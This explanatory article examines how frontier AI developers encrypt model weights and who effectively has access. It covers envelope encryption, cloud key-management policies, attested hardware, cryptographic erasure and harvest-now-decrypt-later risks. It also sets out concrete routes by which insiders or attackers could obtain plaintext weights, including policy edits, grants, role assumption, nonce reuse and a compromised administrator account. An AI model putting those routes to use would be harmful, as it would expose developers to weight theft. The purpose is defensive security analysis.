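# Does holding encrypted model weights count as access? Storage rights, encryption keys and attested hardware

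## What are encrypted model weights, and why does it matter who counts as having access?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model acquires in training. When a chat assistant answers a question, a computer turns the question into numbers and combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to produce an answer. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the company that trained it. The largest models of mid-2025 had from hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. At two bytes each, a trillion weights fill two terabytes. Although that is a large file, anyone who can read it can copy it.

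Encryption scrambles a file so that nobody can use it without a secret number, the key. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, store their weight files encrypted. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, lists encryption among the measures for even the lowest of its five security levels. To use an encrypted weight file, an employee needs permission to fetch the file and permission to use the key, and a company can give these permissions to different people. When a developer states how many people have access to its weights, the figure depends on which permission it counted.

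### Why a stolen copy is hard to take back

Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a finished model. Besides computing power, a thief would need the model's architecture, which is the plan for how the weights fit together, but RAND thought a thief might work this out from the weights. A competitor who stole a model would save just as much. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, describes the marginal cost of serving a stolen model as negligible.

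The thief also escapes the developer's controls. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, discusses these controls in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A developer can monitor what its customers ask, but it cannot monitor a copy running on someone else's machines. It can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever holds the weights can remove the refusals with a little further training. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that the thief could then redistribute the unrestrained version at scale. The developer cannot change the weights in a stolen copy the way it could change a leaked password.

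Nevo accepted in part that the damage from a theft fades because better models soon overtake the stolen one. The model's age matters for competition between countries, although the theft might still give the thief years of advantage. But the developer's newer model doesn't help if someone uses the stolen one to do something terrible.

Few losses of model weights are publicly documented. RAND described at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Both statements can be true if a leak need not be a theft, but neither is very reassuring, because competent spies don't publicize what they steal. In November, Constantin (2026)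 wrote in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI had reportedly recruited from the CIA to deal with foreign espionage. In December, Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, relayed a report that security assessments had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic below RAND's third security level, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees.

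### Why security advice limits the number of people

An attacker can bribe, threaten or impersonate anyone who can access the weights. The roughly thirty experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and RAND considers reducing the number of people with authorised access a critical part of the remedy. Having fewer authorised people also means there are fewer accounts and laptops worth breaking into.

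In a calculation by Nevo, each person with full read access independently has a probability *p* of never leaking the weights, so the probability that none of *n* people leaks them is *pⁿ*. Nevo doubted that any chief executive has 50 employees who each deserve 98% confidence, but even with 50 such people, the chance of no leak is only about 36% (0.98⁵⁰). With 20 people it rises to about 67%, and with 200 it falls below 2%. Nevo said in 2024 that hundreds of people had access even at the companies that took security most seriously.

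The 98% figure is an illustration, and assuming that employees act independently is generous when one foreign intelligence service may be working on several of them at once. The formula also assumes that each person counted could leak usable weights alone, which is the more important assumption for encrypted files. If the people counted can only fetch an encrypted file, the result means very little.

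RAND's experts disagreed about how far to cut the number of people with access to model weights. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to something like the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The people with access develop the models, run the infrastructure, or study what goes on inside a model, and some of that work requires contact with the weights.

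RAND set separate limits for different kinds of access. Its third security level allows up to 100 people to run code of their choice on the weights, through a channel that restricts how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Nevo remarked that everybody has access to the weights in some sense, since anyone can question a public chat assistant and the weights produce the reply. Nobody proposes counting those users, but the example shows that "access" needs a definition before anyone can set a limit on how many people have it.

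It is easier to count who has access to a model's weights than who knows the ideas behind its algorithms. RAND noted in a later study that a developer can centralise weights on secured servers, whereas those ideas spread through code, documents and conversation. A server has a list of permissions that someone can read. Encrypted weights, however, have two lists, one for access to the file and one for access to the key.

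### How a developer locks and unlocks a weight file

A finished weight file might be two terabytes. Before encryption it is plaintext, the cryptographer's word for data in usable form, even if the data aren't text. The developer's software generates a random number called the data key, commonly 256 bits (32 bytes) long, and encrypts the file with it. The result is ciphertext, a file of about the same size that looks like noise to anyone without the data key.

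The data key now needs its own protection, because its 32 bytes, which fit on a slip of paper, are enough to decrypt two terabytes. The accepted practice, described in *Amazon S3 Encryption Client concepts*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, is to encrypt the data key with another key, called the wrapping key. This is known as envelope encryption. The software stores the encrypted data key alongside the ciphertext and erases the plaintext data key from its memory.

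Someone still has to look after the wrapping key. Large organisations generally use a key-management service (KMS), which holds keys and uses them on behalf of callers. AWS gives a web service of this kind as one option. A KMS often relies on a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that does calculations with the key internally and is built not to reveal it. A key policy states who may ask the service to use the key and who may change those rules.

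Some weeks later a server has to run the model. It goes through these steps:

1. The server fetches the ciphertext and the encrypted data key from storage. For this it needs a storage read right.
2. It sends the encrypted data key to the KMS and asks for decryption. The two terabytes stay where they are.
3. The KMS looks up the caller in the key policy. If the caller has a decrypt right, the HSM decrypts the data key with the wrapping key, and the KMS returns the data key to the server.
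4. The server decrypts the file with the data key. The weights are now plaintext in its memory, and the model can run.

The server received the data key but never the wrapping key. A caller that keeps a copy of the data key can decrypt that file again later without calling the KMS, even if its decrypt right has since been withdrawn.

In the older picture of encryption, whoever knows the key controls the file. With a key management service (KMS), the condition changes from "knowing the key" to "having authorization in the KMS API policy", as Pattern Labs and Anthropic put it. In a well-run system, no employee knows the wrapping key, so a developer could truthfully report that nobody has it even though dozens of people can use it.

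There may also be more than one wrapping key. AWS's encryption software lets users protect the same data key with several wrapping keys, and decrypting any one of the encrypted copies is enough to open the data. This helps if one key service fails, but counting the people with access then requires checking the policy of every wrapping key, including any that an engineer set up for emergencies and has not used since.

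### One person with the file, another with the key

A backup engineer who copies weight files between data centres might have a storage read right but not be listed in the key policy. A key engineer who maintains the KMS might have a decrypt right for the wrapping key but no storage right to read the weight files or the encrypted data keys stored beside them.

How many of the two engineers have access to the weights depends on what counts as access. If it means being able to fetch the file, only the backup engineer has it. If it means being able to use the key, only the key engineer does. Both have access if either permission is enough, and neither does if both permissions are required. A developer could therefore truthfully report that zero, one or two people have access.

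There is a good case for counting zero people, because neither engineer can produce usable weights alone, which is the test in Nevo's formula. But the two of them can do it together, and so can an attacker who has taken over both their accounts. The backup engineer could also copy the ciphertext and the encrypted data key today and wait for someone to decrypt the key.

Permissions can also change. If the key engineer's account can also edit the storage permissions, he can give himself permission to read the files in about a minute, so an outsider can conclude very little from his absence from today's list of readers. A useful notion here is effective access, which is the ability to obtain plaintext weights, including by changing settings that one controls. To measure it, a reviewer needs to know who can edit the lists as well as who is on them.

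Security guidance does not always separate permission to download the encrypted weights from permission to use the key. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to protecting AI systems, includes a control for encrypting model weights and restricting access to authorised personnel. A company might restrict only one of the two permissions and believe it had met the control.

### Where the boundary of access could run

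Weights that are encrypted in storage have to be decrypted in practice before a computer can run the model, because methods for calculating on encrypted data were still too slow for large models as of 2025, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. An ordinary server therefore holds the weights as plaintext in its memory while the model runs, and an administrator of the machine may be able to read them there without calling the KMS.

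A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its memory. The server can decrypt the weights and run the model inside the TEE, where even the machine's operating system cannot reach them.

Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, of what hardware and software is running. It includes cryptographic fingerprints of the software, called measurements, which a key service can compare with values the developer has approved.

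Confidential computing uses the two together. It allows a key policy to authorize approved software instead of named people. The KMS sends the data key only to a TEE whose measurements match, a condition called the key-release rule. Under such a rule, there may be no employee with the right to decrypt, so a count of key users comes to zero for a very different reason than in the case of the two engineers.

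There are, then, three places where a developer could draw the line around "people with access":

- The right to read storage. Everyone who can fetch the weight file counts, encrypted or not. The backup engineer is inside this line.
- Custody of the key. A person counts if they hold the key, may have the KMS use it, or can change its policy. The key engineer is inside this line, and the backup engineer is not.
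- Control of the rule that releases the key to approved software. A person counts if they can add a program to the approved list or rewrite the condition, since they could have the key sent to a program that copies the weights out.

The same person can be in all three. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the administrator account of a developer's cloud, finds the encrypted weights in storage, and edits the key policy so that the KMS will decrypt them.

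## What can someone do with the encrypted files alone?

A backup engineer with permission to read the storage can copy a two-terabyte weight file onto a disk and carry it out of the building, but the copy is unreadable without the data key. If it stays unreadable for as long as anyone wants the weights, a developer can reasonably not count the engineer as having access.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that nobody can decrypt the weights without the key, so they let a developer keep the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage, with weaker protection than the machines that run the model. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) go further in *CryptoTensors*. They designed a format for encrypted weight files on the assumption that an attacker already has the whole file but no key, and they consider such a file safe to post on a public model-sharing site.

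Even when a weight file is well encrypted, its size reveals roughly how many weights the model has. In the CryptoTensors format, the header also stays readable so that software can locate each tensor (a block of weights). The header lists every tensor's name and shape, from which a thief can learn a good deal about the model's architecture. The format also lets users encrypt only some of the tensors to save time, so an "encrypted" file may contain plaintext weights.

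### How long would it take to guess the key?

A 128-bit key is a string of 128 ones and zeros, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If a thief's machine tests 10¹⁸ keys a second, trying them all takes 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds. That is about 10¹³ years, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. On average, the thief would find the right key halfway through the search.

Each extra bit doubles the search time, so a 256-bit key, the usual length for a data key, would take 2¹²⁸ times as long as a 128-bit key, or nearly 4 × 10⁵¹ years. Even a machine a million times faster would need ten million years for the 128-bit key.

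These figures assume that the key is random. If a software fault limits the possible keys to 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion), the same machine can try them all in about a microsecond. The keys would still be 256 bits long, and the encrypted file would look no different.

A thief might also look for a weakness in the cipher, the method that scrambles the data. The most widely used cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2001. AES scrambles data in ten rounds with a 128-bit key and fourteen with a 256-bit key. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that an AI model found on a version of AES-128 cut down to seven rounds. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier ones, but it doesn't break the full cipher.

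The attack would be useless to a weight thief even against the weakened version, because it requires the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ inputs that the attacker chooses. Someone with a stolen file can't choose any inputs, and two terabytes contain only about 2³⁷ of the 16-byte blocks that AES works on.

The low cost of the research is more worrying. Anthropic put the computing cost at roughly $100,000. The model took a week to find the attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. If cryptanalysis is becoming this cheap, assumptions about how long a cipher will last deserve less confidence than they did a few years ago.

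### Keeping a stolen copy until it opens

The paper that allows weaker storage for encrypted weights also lists theft of those weights as a risk. A thief can keep the file until a way to decrypt it appears, which is called "harvest now, decrypt later". Spies already do this with intercepted messages. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says that adversaries are collecting encrypted communications, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*.

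The two pieces of advice are compatible, since losing the ciphertext does no immediate harm. But the loss is permanent, because the backup engineer keeps whatever he copied even after the developer withdraws his storage right. A list of current readers therefore leaves out anyone who kept a copy after losing access.

The thief could most easily decrypt the copy if the data key leaked. Every server that loads the model handles the key, and a badly configured server might write it to a log or include it in a crash report. The thief could also take over an account that has permission to decrypt the data key. The encrypted data key is stored beside the weight file, so he probably copied both, and a single request from that account to the key-management service (KMS) would give him the plaintext key. If the wrapping key leaks, every file it protects is exposed. For this reason, Pattern Labs and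 Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies of a model with the same KMS key.

A developer can also use a sound cipher badly. AES-GCM, a common way of applying AES to large amounts of data, combines the key with a number called a nonce, which the software must never use twice with the same key. From the two it generates a stream of random-looking bits, *S*. It then combines the plaintext *P* with *S* by an operation called exclusive-or, written ⊕, to give the ciphertext *C* = *P* ⊕ *S*. Combining anything with itself in this way gives zero. If the software encrypts two files with the same key and nonce, *S* therefore cancels out:

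*C*₁ ⊕ *C*₂ = *P*₁ ⊕ *P*₂

Suppose the first file is an old model that the developer has since released to the public. The thief knows *P*₁, so he can calculate *P*₂ = *C*₁ ⊕ *C*₂ ⊕ *P*₁. This gives him the secret model without the key, up to the length of the shorter file. If both models are secret, he learns only how they differ.

Such accidents are more likely with weight files because the files are so large. With one key and one nonce, AES-GCM can encrypt just under 69 gigabytes before the counter that generates *S* runs out. A two-terabyte file therefore needs at least 30 pieces, each with a fresh nonce or a fresh key. The total amount of data encrypted under one key should also be limited. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a company is more likely to exceed this limit if it encrypts many models under one key or, for many ciphers, if it encrypts the same weights repeatedly. Zhu and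 colleagues avoid most of these problems by giving every tensor its own random key and nonce.

### Which kind of encryption is under threat?

AES is a symmetric cipher, which means the same key encrypts and decrypts. Public-key methods use a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt, so two computers that have never shared a secret can set up a secure connection. The best-known public-key methods are RSA and a family based on elliptic curves.

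A typical encrypted weight file depends on both symmetric and public-key cryptography. A symmetric cipher protects the weights themselves. When a server requests the data key from the KMS, the key usually travels over a connection set up with a public-key method. Some software also wraps the data key with an RSA public key, in which case the stored copy of the data key is only as safe as RSA.

A large quantum computer, if one is built, would break RSA and elliptic-curve methods but weaken AES much less. The best general quantum search takes roughly the square root of the number of possible keys, which is 2⁶⁴ steps for a 128-bit key and 2¹²⁸ for a 256-bit key. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, 2⁶⁴ steps take about 18 seconds and 2¹²⁸ take about 10¹³ years. No quantum computer comes anywhere near that speed, but the difference is a good reason to use 256-bit keys for anything that has to stay secret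 for decades.

Ordinary computers can also break RSA if the key is short. An RSA public key contains a large number made by multiplying two primes, and anyone who can find the primes can work out the private key. In 2020 researchers found the primes of an 829-bit number, which took about as much computing as 2,700 processor cores can do in a year.

An 829-bit RSA key can be broken while a 128-bit AES key remains secure, because factoring methods are far quicker than trying every possible key. RSA therefore needs much longer keys for the same strength. Faster factoring doesn't weaken a 256-bit AES key, but it matters to a developer that wrapped a data key with a short RSA key some years ago. A thief who took the wrapped key along with the weight file could factor the RSA key, recover the data key and decrypt the weights.

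The most recent findings are harder to assess. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on December 5 that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a programming error will not remove them. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and are withholding their methods. They expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, public-key methods designed to withstand quantum computers, in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Their most critical systems will move sooner.

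Three days earlier, the US government's cyber policy office (ONCD) and two of its security agencies (NSA and CISA) had said that the discoveries affect some cryptography in current use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat". None of these statements names an algorithm. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complained that this left the public to work from small clues.

Some of the alarm came from people confusing the secret findings with research on lattices that Anthropic had published on November 30. Lattices are the mathematical objects behind the main post-quantum standards. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the new quantum algorithms don't break these standards, because they gain their advantage only at sizes far larger than the standards use. NIST (2026) remains confident in the standards. *NSA urges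 faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic was slightly less confident about their long-run mathematics, and that the US government had moved its own deadline for adopting quantum-resistant encryption from 2035 to 2030.

A spy could decrypt a stolen weight file by exploiting a weakness in a public-key method, even if AES has none. Suppose he has copied the ciphertext and recorded the connection on which the KMS sent the data key to a server. If he can later break the public-key method that set up the connection, he can read the key and decrypt the file. Switching to a post-quantum method in 2027 would protect only connections made after the switch, so he could still use a recording from 2026.

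In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced in July, the cryptographer Matthew Green thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is already replacing its public-key methods. He may well be right about data encrypted in the future, but a file that has already been stolen keeps the protection it had when it was taken.

### How long is a stolen copy worth opening?

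Stolen encrypted weights are useful to a thief only if they can be decrypted while their contents still matter. The weights soon lose commercial value but, as Nevo pointed out, they stay dangerous for longer. Secrets in the training data can matter for even longer, since a patient's history is still sensitive after a better model comes out. Zhu and colleagues note that models adapted with medical, legal or financial records often inherit the sensitivity of those records.

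A key is much more likely to leak over thirty years than over three, though the extra time makes no practical difference to guessing a random key. Suppose the key has a chance *q* of leaking in any one year, independently of other years, and the weights matter for *T* years. The chance that the stolen copy can be decrypted while the weights still matter is then 1 − (1 − *q*)*ᵀ*. With *q* at 2%, that is about 6% over three years and 18% over ten.

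The 2% is only an illustration, and the chances may not be independent, since a single cryptographic breakthrough could open many old files at once. The calculation still roughly describes the engineer's position. He is much less dangerous than someone with the plaintext, who can run the model immediately, but he could still end up with the weights, and the chance of that grows for as long as the key exists.

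### A terabyte of weights and a 32-byte key

If each weight takes one byte, a model with a trillion weights fills about one terabyte. The 256-bit key that decrypts it takes 32 bytes, so the file is about 30 billion times larger than its key. At one megabyte per second, transferring the file takes about eleven and a half days, compared with 32 millionths of a second for the key.

Someone who already has the encrypted weights no longer needs to move a terabyte of data out of a monitored network, which is the slow and conspicuous part of stealing them. Some developers limit how much data may leave their networks to prevent weight theft, but these limits do little to stop someone who needs only the key.

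Giving each tensor its own key adds little to what a thief has to steal. A CryptoTensors file with a thousand tensors has a thousand data keys, but together they take up only 32 kilobytes. The thief could also steal the single master key that encrypts them all.

Keeping encrypted weights in weaker storage therefore makes the large file easier to steal and leaves almost all of the protection to the key. The developer may be right to accept that, since guarding 32 bytes well is more practical than guarding every backup of a terabyte file. But it can't then rely on the file's size to hinder a thief who gets the key.

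### Deleting a file by destroying its key

The same asymmetry can help the developer. To delete a weight file, it has to find and overwrite every copy, including the backups and whatever the engineer took home. If it instead destroys the key, which is called cryptographic erasure, all the copies become useless at once, even those it doesn't know about.

A developer that suspects someone has stolen its ciphertext can use the technique without losing the model:

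1. It decrypts the weights on a secure machine and encrypts them again with a new data key.
2. It protects the new data key with a new wrapping key and checks that the new file opens.
3. It destroys the old data key and the old wrapping key, including any backups of either.

The new data key is essential. If a developer skipped the slow work of re-encrypting the weights and only wrapped the old data key with a new wrapping key, its servers would keep using the key that opens the stolen file, and a later leak of that key would still expose the weights. Routine key rotation often leaves a similar gap, because key services tend to keep old wrapping keys so that old files remain readable.

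Erasure fails if a usable copy of the key survives. A server may have saved the data key, or an engineer may have wrapped it with a second wrapping key for emergencies. Some key services also wait days or weeks before deleting a key, in case the customer made a mistake, and until then anyone who can cancel the deletion can restore the key. If a spy recorded the data key on its way to a server, the developer cannot destroy that recording. The thief may not need the key if the cipher is broken or the software reused a nonce.

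Destroying a key also has no effect on unencrypted copies of the weights. When training takes place outside a trusted execution environment (TEE), the finished weights exist as plaintext before anyone encrypts them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend destroying that plaintext once the encrypted version is ready, because a forgotten copy would be easier to steal than the encrypted one. A thief who finds a plaintext copy on an old training server doesn't need the encrypted file.

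## Who can use the key, and who can give themselves permission to use it?

Cloud storage services often encrypt a file when they write it to disk and decrypt it when someone with permission requests it. A backup engineer with that permission receives the decrypted weights rather than ciphertext. Whether the right to read a storage system gives someone usable weights therefore depends on how its encryption is set up, and two developers that both describe their weights as encrypted may have set it up differently.

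### What the storage service gives a reader

Amazon S3, AWS's storage service, has automatically encrypted every new upload since January 2023, using keys that Amazon manages by default. According to AWS's *Protecting data with server-side encryption*, authorised users get encrypted files the same way as unencrypted ones, including through sharing links. The encryption protects the weights if someone steals a disk from an Amazon data centre, but not from an employee with a storage read right, who receives plaintext when they request the file.

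The developer can instead use a key in AWS's key-management service (KMS) and write its own policy for that key. To download the file, a reader then also needs the right to decrypt with that key, as AWS explains. S3 gets the data key from the KMS, decrypts the file and discards the key, so the reader receives the weights without handling the data key. A reader without the decrypt right gets an error message and doesn't even receive the ciphertext.

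This set-up is a good safeguard against mistakes. On its security blog, AWS describes a storage team that accidentally gives the wrong people access to some files. Those people still can't download the files, because a separate team manages the key and never gave them permission to use it. But the developer has to choose its own key. If it asks for KMS encryption without naming a key, S3 uses one that AWS manages. According to AWS, such a key works only for users within the developer's cloud account. The developer can't change that key's policy, though, so it can't use the policy to keep out one of its own engineers.

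Some accounts need a decrypt right just to save files. A two-terabyte file has to go to S3 in parts, and AWS requires a decrypt right for this kind of upload. The account that stores new weights after training can therefore also decrypt them if it has permission to read the storage.

A customer-managed key works differently in other clouds. Google Cloud gives the decrypt right to an automated account called a service agent, which decrypts files for anyone with a storage read right, so readers need no permission on the key. Similarly, in Microsoft's Azure, the key administrator authorises an identity belonging to the storage account, which then unwraps the key whenever someone reads or writes a file. If the developer disables the key, requests fail for all users, according to Microsoft's *Customer-managed keys for Azure Storage encryption*. With either company, the developer can shut everyone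 out at once, but it can't use the key's permissions to block some storage readers and allow others.

The developer can also encrypt the weights before uploading them. AWS's *Protecting data by using client-side encryption* explains that S3 plays no part in encrypting or decrypting the file, and handles it like any other. The reader downloads ciphertext and has to request the data key from the KMS directly. S3 may add its own layer of encryption, but it removes only that layer when someone downloads the file.

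| Set-up | With a storage read right only | With a decrypt right as well |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3, default keys | Plaintext weights | No separate decrypt right exists |
| Google or Azure storage, customer-managed key | Plaintext weights, as long as the service can use the key | No difference |
| Amazon S3, customer-managed KMS key | An error message | Plaintext weights |
| Weights encrypted before upload | Ciphertext and the encrypted data key | The data key, which opens the weights |

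A backup engineer who copies the weights is unable to read them only if the developer encrypts them before upload. With Amazon's default keys, or with Google's or Microsoft's storage, everyone who can read the storage can get the plaintext weights. A developer is wrong to leave these people out of its count of people with access because the files are "encrypted at rest".

S3 also lets the customer supply the key with each request, so anyone with a copy of the key and permission to read the storage can download the plaintext. AWS turned this option off by default for new storage areas in April 2026.

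### The HSM keeps one key and the caller gets the other

The data key decrypts the weights, so a developer's staff may be able to decrypt them even if nobody can extract the wrapping key from the hardware security module (HSM). According to AWS's *Generate data keys*, customers can't download the symmetric keys in its Key Management Service (KMS), but the service gives them data keys to use outside it.

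The HSM still helps because it stops a thief from copying the wrapping key and using it to unwrap every data key it protects on his own computer, without anyone noticing. Instead, he has to request each data key from the KMS, which can refuse or record the request. This is strong protection for a company with millions of separately encrypted customer records, but much weaker for a developer with one very valuable model, since a single successful request may be enough to decrypt it.

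The KMS also has no control over a data key after returning it. AWS does not store, manage or track its customers' data keys. A log can show that an account requested a data key, but not whether the account's owner then saved the key elsewhere.

### Withdrawing permission from someone who has the data key

An engineer who saved the data key before the developer withdrew his right to decrypt can still open any copy of the weight file he can get.

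AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* describes a similar case with a virtual disk attached to a cloud server:

1. When the customer attaches the disk, AWS uses the wrapping key to decrypt the disk's data key and passes the data key to special hardware in the server.
2. The customer makes the wrapping key unusable. The KMS starts refusing requests almost immediately, but the server goes on reading and writing the disk with the data key it already has.
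3. When the customer detaches the disk, AWS removes the data key from the hardware. The next attempt to attach the disk fails.

Here the hardware holds the data key, and AWS removes it at a known point. An ordinary program that decrypts a weight file could save a copy of the key anywhere, and restarting the server would not remove that copy.

To shut out the engineer, the developer has to re-encrypt the weights, as it would after a theft, and delete the old ciphertext from storage. Until it does, its list of current key users may omit former users who kept the data key. If 10 people have a decrypt right today and another 15 have lost theirs since the last re-encryption, up to 25 could have the data key.

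This problem mainly concerns weights that the developer encrypted before uploading, because their readers handle the data key. When S3 decrypts the weights, readers never get the data key, so withdrawing a reader's right to decrypt stops him from downloading the file again. He can still use any plaintext he kept from an earlier download.

Routine rotation of the wrapping key doesn't lock out former users. AWS states that rotation will not reduce the effect of a compromised data key. On Azure, rotation changes only how the storage account's main encryption key is protected.

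To fully replace a key under Google Cloud's instructions, the customer has to find the storage areas and programs that use the old key, re-encrypt every file with the new one, disable the old key versions, and then watch for anything that stops working.

### Who can edit the key policy?

When a customer creates a key through the AWS website, the standard policy distinguishes between key users, who can decrypt with the key, and key administrators, who can manage it but can't decrypt with it. AWS's *Default key policy* warns that administrators can change the policy to give themselves the permissions they lack. A developer that counts only key users therefore leaves out people who could gain the ability to decrypt with one policy edit.

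Key administrators don't even have to edit the policy. They may have other ways to let someone use the key:

- They can create a grant, a permission attached to the key separately from its policy. Someone who reads only the policy won't see it.
- They can change the key's tags, which are labels that some companies use in their access rules. If a rule lets an account use every key labelled "testing", putting that label on the key for the weights gives the account access to it.
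- If the key is of a type that works in several regions, they can create a replica in another region. The replica has a key policy of its own.

The standard policy also uses wildcards, which allow every operation whose name begins with a certain word. When AWS adds a matching operation, key administrators can use it without anyone at the developer deciding to allow it.

The people named in the key's policy may be only a small share of those who can use the key. The standard policy gives the developer's whole cloud account control of the key and lets the account's administrators grant permissions through IAM, AWS's general permission system. If a program creates a key without specifying a policy, the policy contains only that statement. It then names no individuals, so anyone who wants to know who can decrypt has to check the account's IAM permissions. An AWS support article notes that when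 the account is the key administrator, anyone in it with sufficient IAM permissions can modify the key.

The policy can also name another company's account, such as a contractor's. AWS's *Examining the key policy* explains that that account's administrators can then pass the permission on to their own users. The developer would see only one entry in its key policy, however many people the contractor had authorised.

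A developer can tighten these permissions with an AWS condition that stops the account from delegating use of the key through IAM. Some developers may hesitate to go further and remove the account from the policy, because they could lock themselves out. If the policy names only one user and someone deletes that user, the developer has to ask AWS Support to restore access. To try to prevent this, AWS checks that whoever creates a key will still be able to change its policy.

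A key policy that nobody can edit is therefore unusual, and any count of who has effective access should include the people who can edit it. It should also include anyone who can sign in as the account's root user, which the customer can't delete without closing the account. AWS advises customers to use the root user only in emergencies, but it also works at other times. The support desk matters too, because an impostor might trick its staff into restoring access.

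### Roles, automated accounts and copies of the key

Key policies often name roles instead of people. A role is an identity that a person or program takes on temporarily, and AWS recommends roles because their credentials expire. A role named in a key policy could be one that only one server uses or one that forty engineers can take on. A separate policy, attached to the role, determines who can take it on. Anyone who can edit that policy can give themselves permission to decrypt without changing the key policy.

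The servers that run a model also need the decrypt right, so some of the most important key users are automated accounts. A single cloud service may use several permissions. In AWS's example, Deadline Cloud creates multiple grants on a customer's key, each for a different part of the service that has to encrypt or decrypt data. An engineer who can change the software that runs under an automated account can make it decrypt the weights and send him a copy, so a developer who counts only the people with the decrypt right may miss him. The developer can reduce this risk if the KMS uses attestation to check which software is making the request.

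Backups of the wrapping key create another way in. Suppose an administrator can restore a backup to a second key service where he controls the permissions. The original HSM has never revealed the key, and the original policy still doesn't let him decrypt, but he can now use the restored copy. Companies that generate a key themselves and import it into the cloud also have to look after their own copy, and anyone who can open the safe where they keep it shares custody of the key.

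These routes can be combined. For example, an engineer might be able to edit a script that runs under an account that can switch to a role with the decrypt right. To find everyone with effective access, a developer would start with the accounts that can decrypt today, then add anyone who can take on one of those accounts, control its software or change a rule in their own favour. It would repeat this for each person or account added until the list stopped growing.

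Requiring two people to approve a change can shorten the list. Suppose six administrators can each edit the key policy alone, and each has a 98% chance of staying honest, as in Nevo's illustration. The chance that at least one of them turns is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. If every edit needs two of the six, at least two have to turn. The chance of that is

1 − 0.98⁶ − 6 × 0.02 × 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.6%.

The improvement is large, but it depends on the administrators acting independently and the second person reading what he approves. The rule also has to cover every route to the key. An administrator who can switch the rule off or sign in as the root user can still get the key by himself, so the developer should count him as having access.

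### A compromised cloud administrator

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example in which an attacker uses an administrator's powers to decrypt the weights. The developer in the example keeps its weights and its key in the same AWS account:

1. The attacker takes over the developer's AWS administrator account.
2. He looks through the storage and finds the encrypted weights.
3. He finds out which KMS key encrypts them.
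4. He edits the key policy to give himself a decrypt right.
5. He uses the KMS to decrypt the weights.

AWS's systems work as designed during the attack, because administrators are supposed to be able to edit policies. The attacker doesn't break a cipher or extract anything from an HSM. The account he took over might not have been on the list of key users before the fourth step. The real administrator could have done the same thing at any time, and so could someone who tricked him into revealing his password or hacked his laptop.

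Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that whoever can edit the key policy "can technically decrypt" the weights. This is a little too strong as a general rule, because they assume that an attacker can get the encrypted file. A key administrator without access to the storage would still need someone to give them a copy. In many companies the difference may not matter, since a cloud administrator can often control both the storage and the key.

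The developer could keep the key in a separate cloud account with different administrators. An attacker who took over the storage account would then have the encrypted weights but couldn't edit the key policy to let themselves decrypt them. This works only if nobody administers both accounts and the key policy doesn't give the storage account control over the key.

In a 2022 theft from LastPass, a password manager company, the attacker went after someone who already had the keys. The attacker first broke into an employee's laptop and took some encrypted company credentials. The UK's data-protection regulator reports that LastPass believed the decryption keys were still safe because they were in the account vaults of four senior employees, outside the area the attacker had reached (ICO, 2025).

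The attacker then targeted one of the four engineers. According to Alberta's privacy regulator, the OIPC, the attacker installed malware on the engineer's home computer and got into a company vault. The vault contained both the access keys and the decryption keys for the company's backups on Amazon S3. TechTarget's *LastPass breach tied to hack of engineers home computer* confirms that the attacker needed both.

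LastPass's backups required one key for storage access and another for decryption, but the company kept both in the same vault, so an attacker who got in through one engineer obtained both. The ICO later fined LastPass for failing to take appropriate security measures. The case involved customer data, but a developer could easily make the same mistake with model weights.

### Where should the key service run?

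Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the KMS that protects the weights. The choice changes who could decrypt them.

The most convenient option is the cloud provider's own KMS, in the developer's account. It may already be able to check attestations, which would save the developer from building that part. But anyone who takes over the right administrator account can edit the policy, as in the example above. The provider also "essentially has access" to the KMS, because it controls the data centre and the network, and could bypass the developer's policies.

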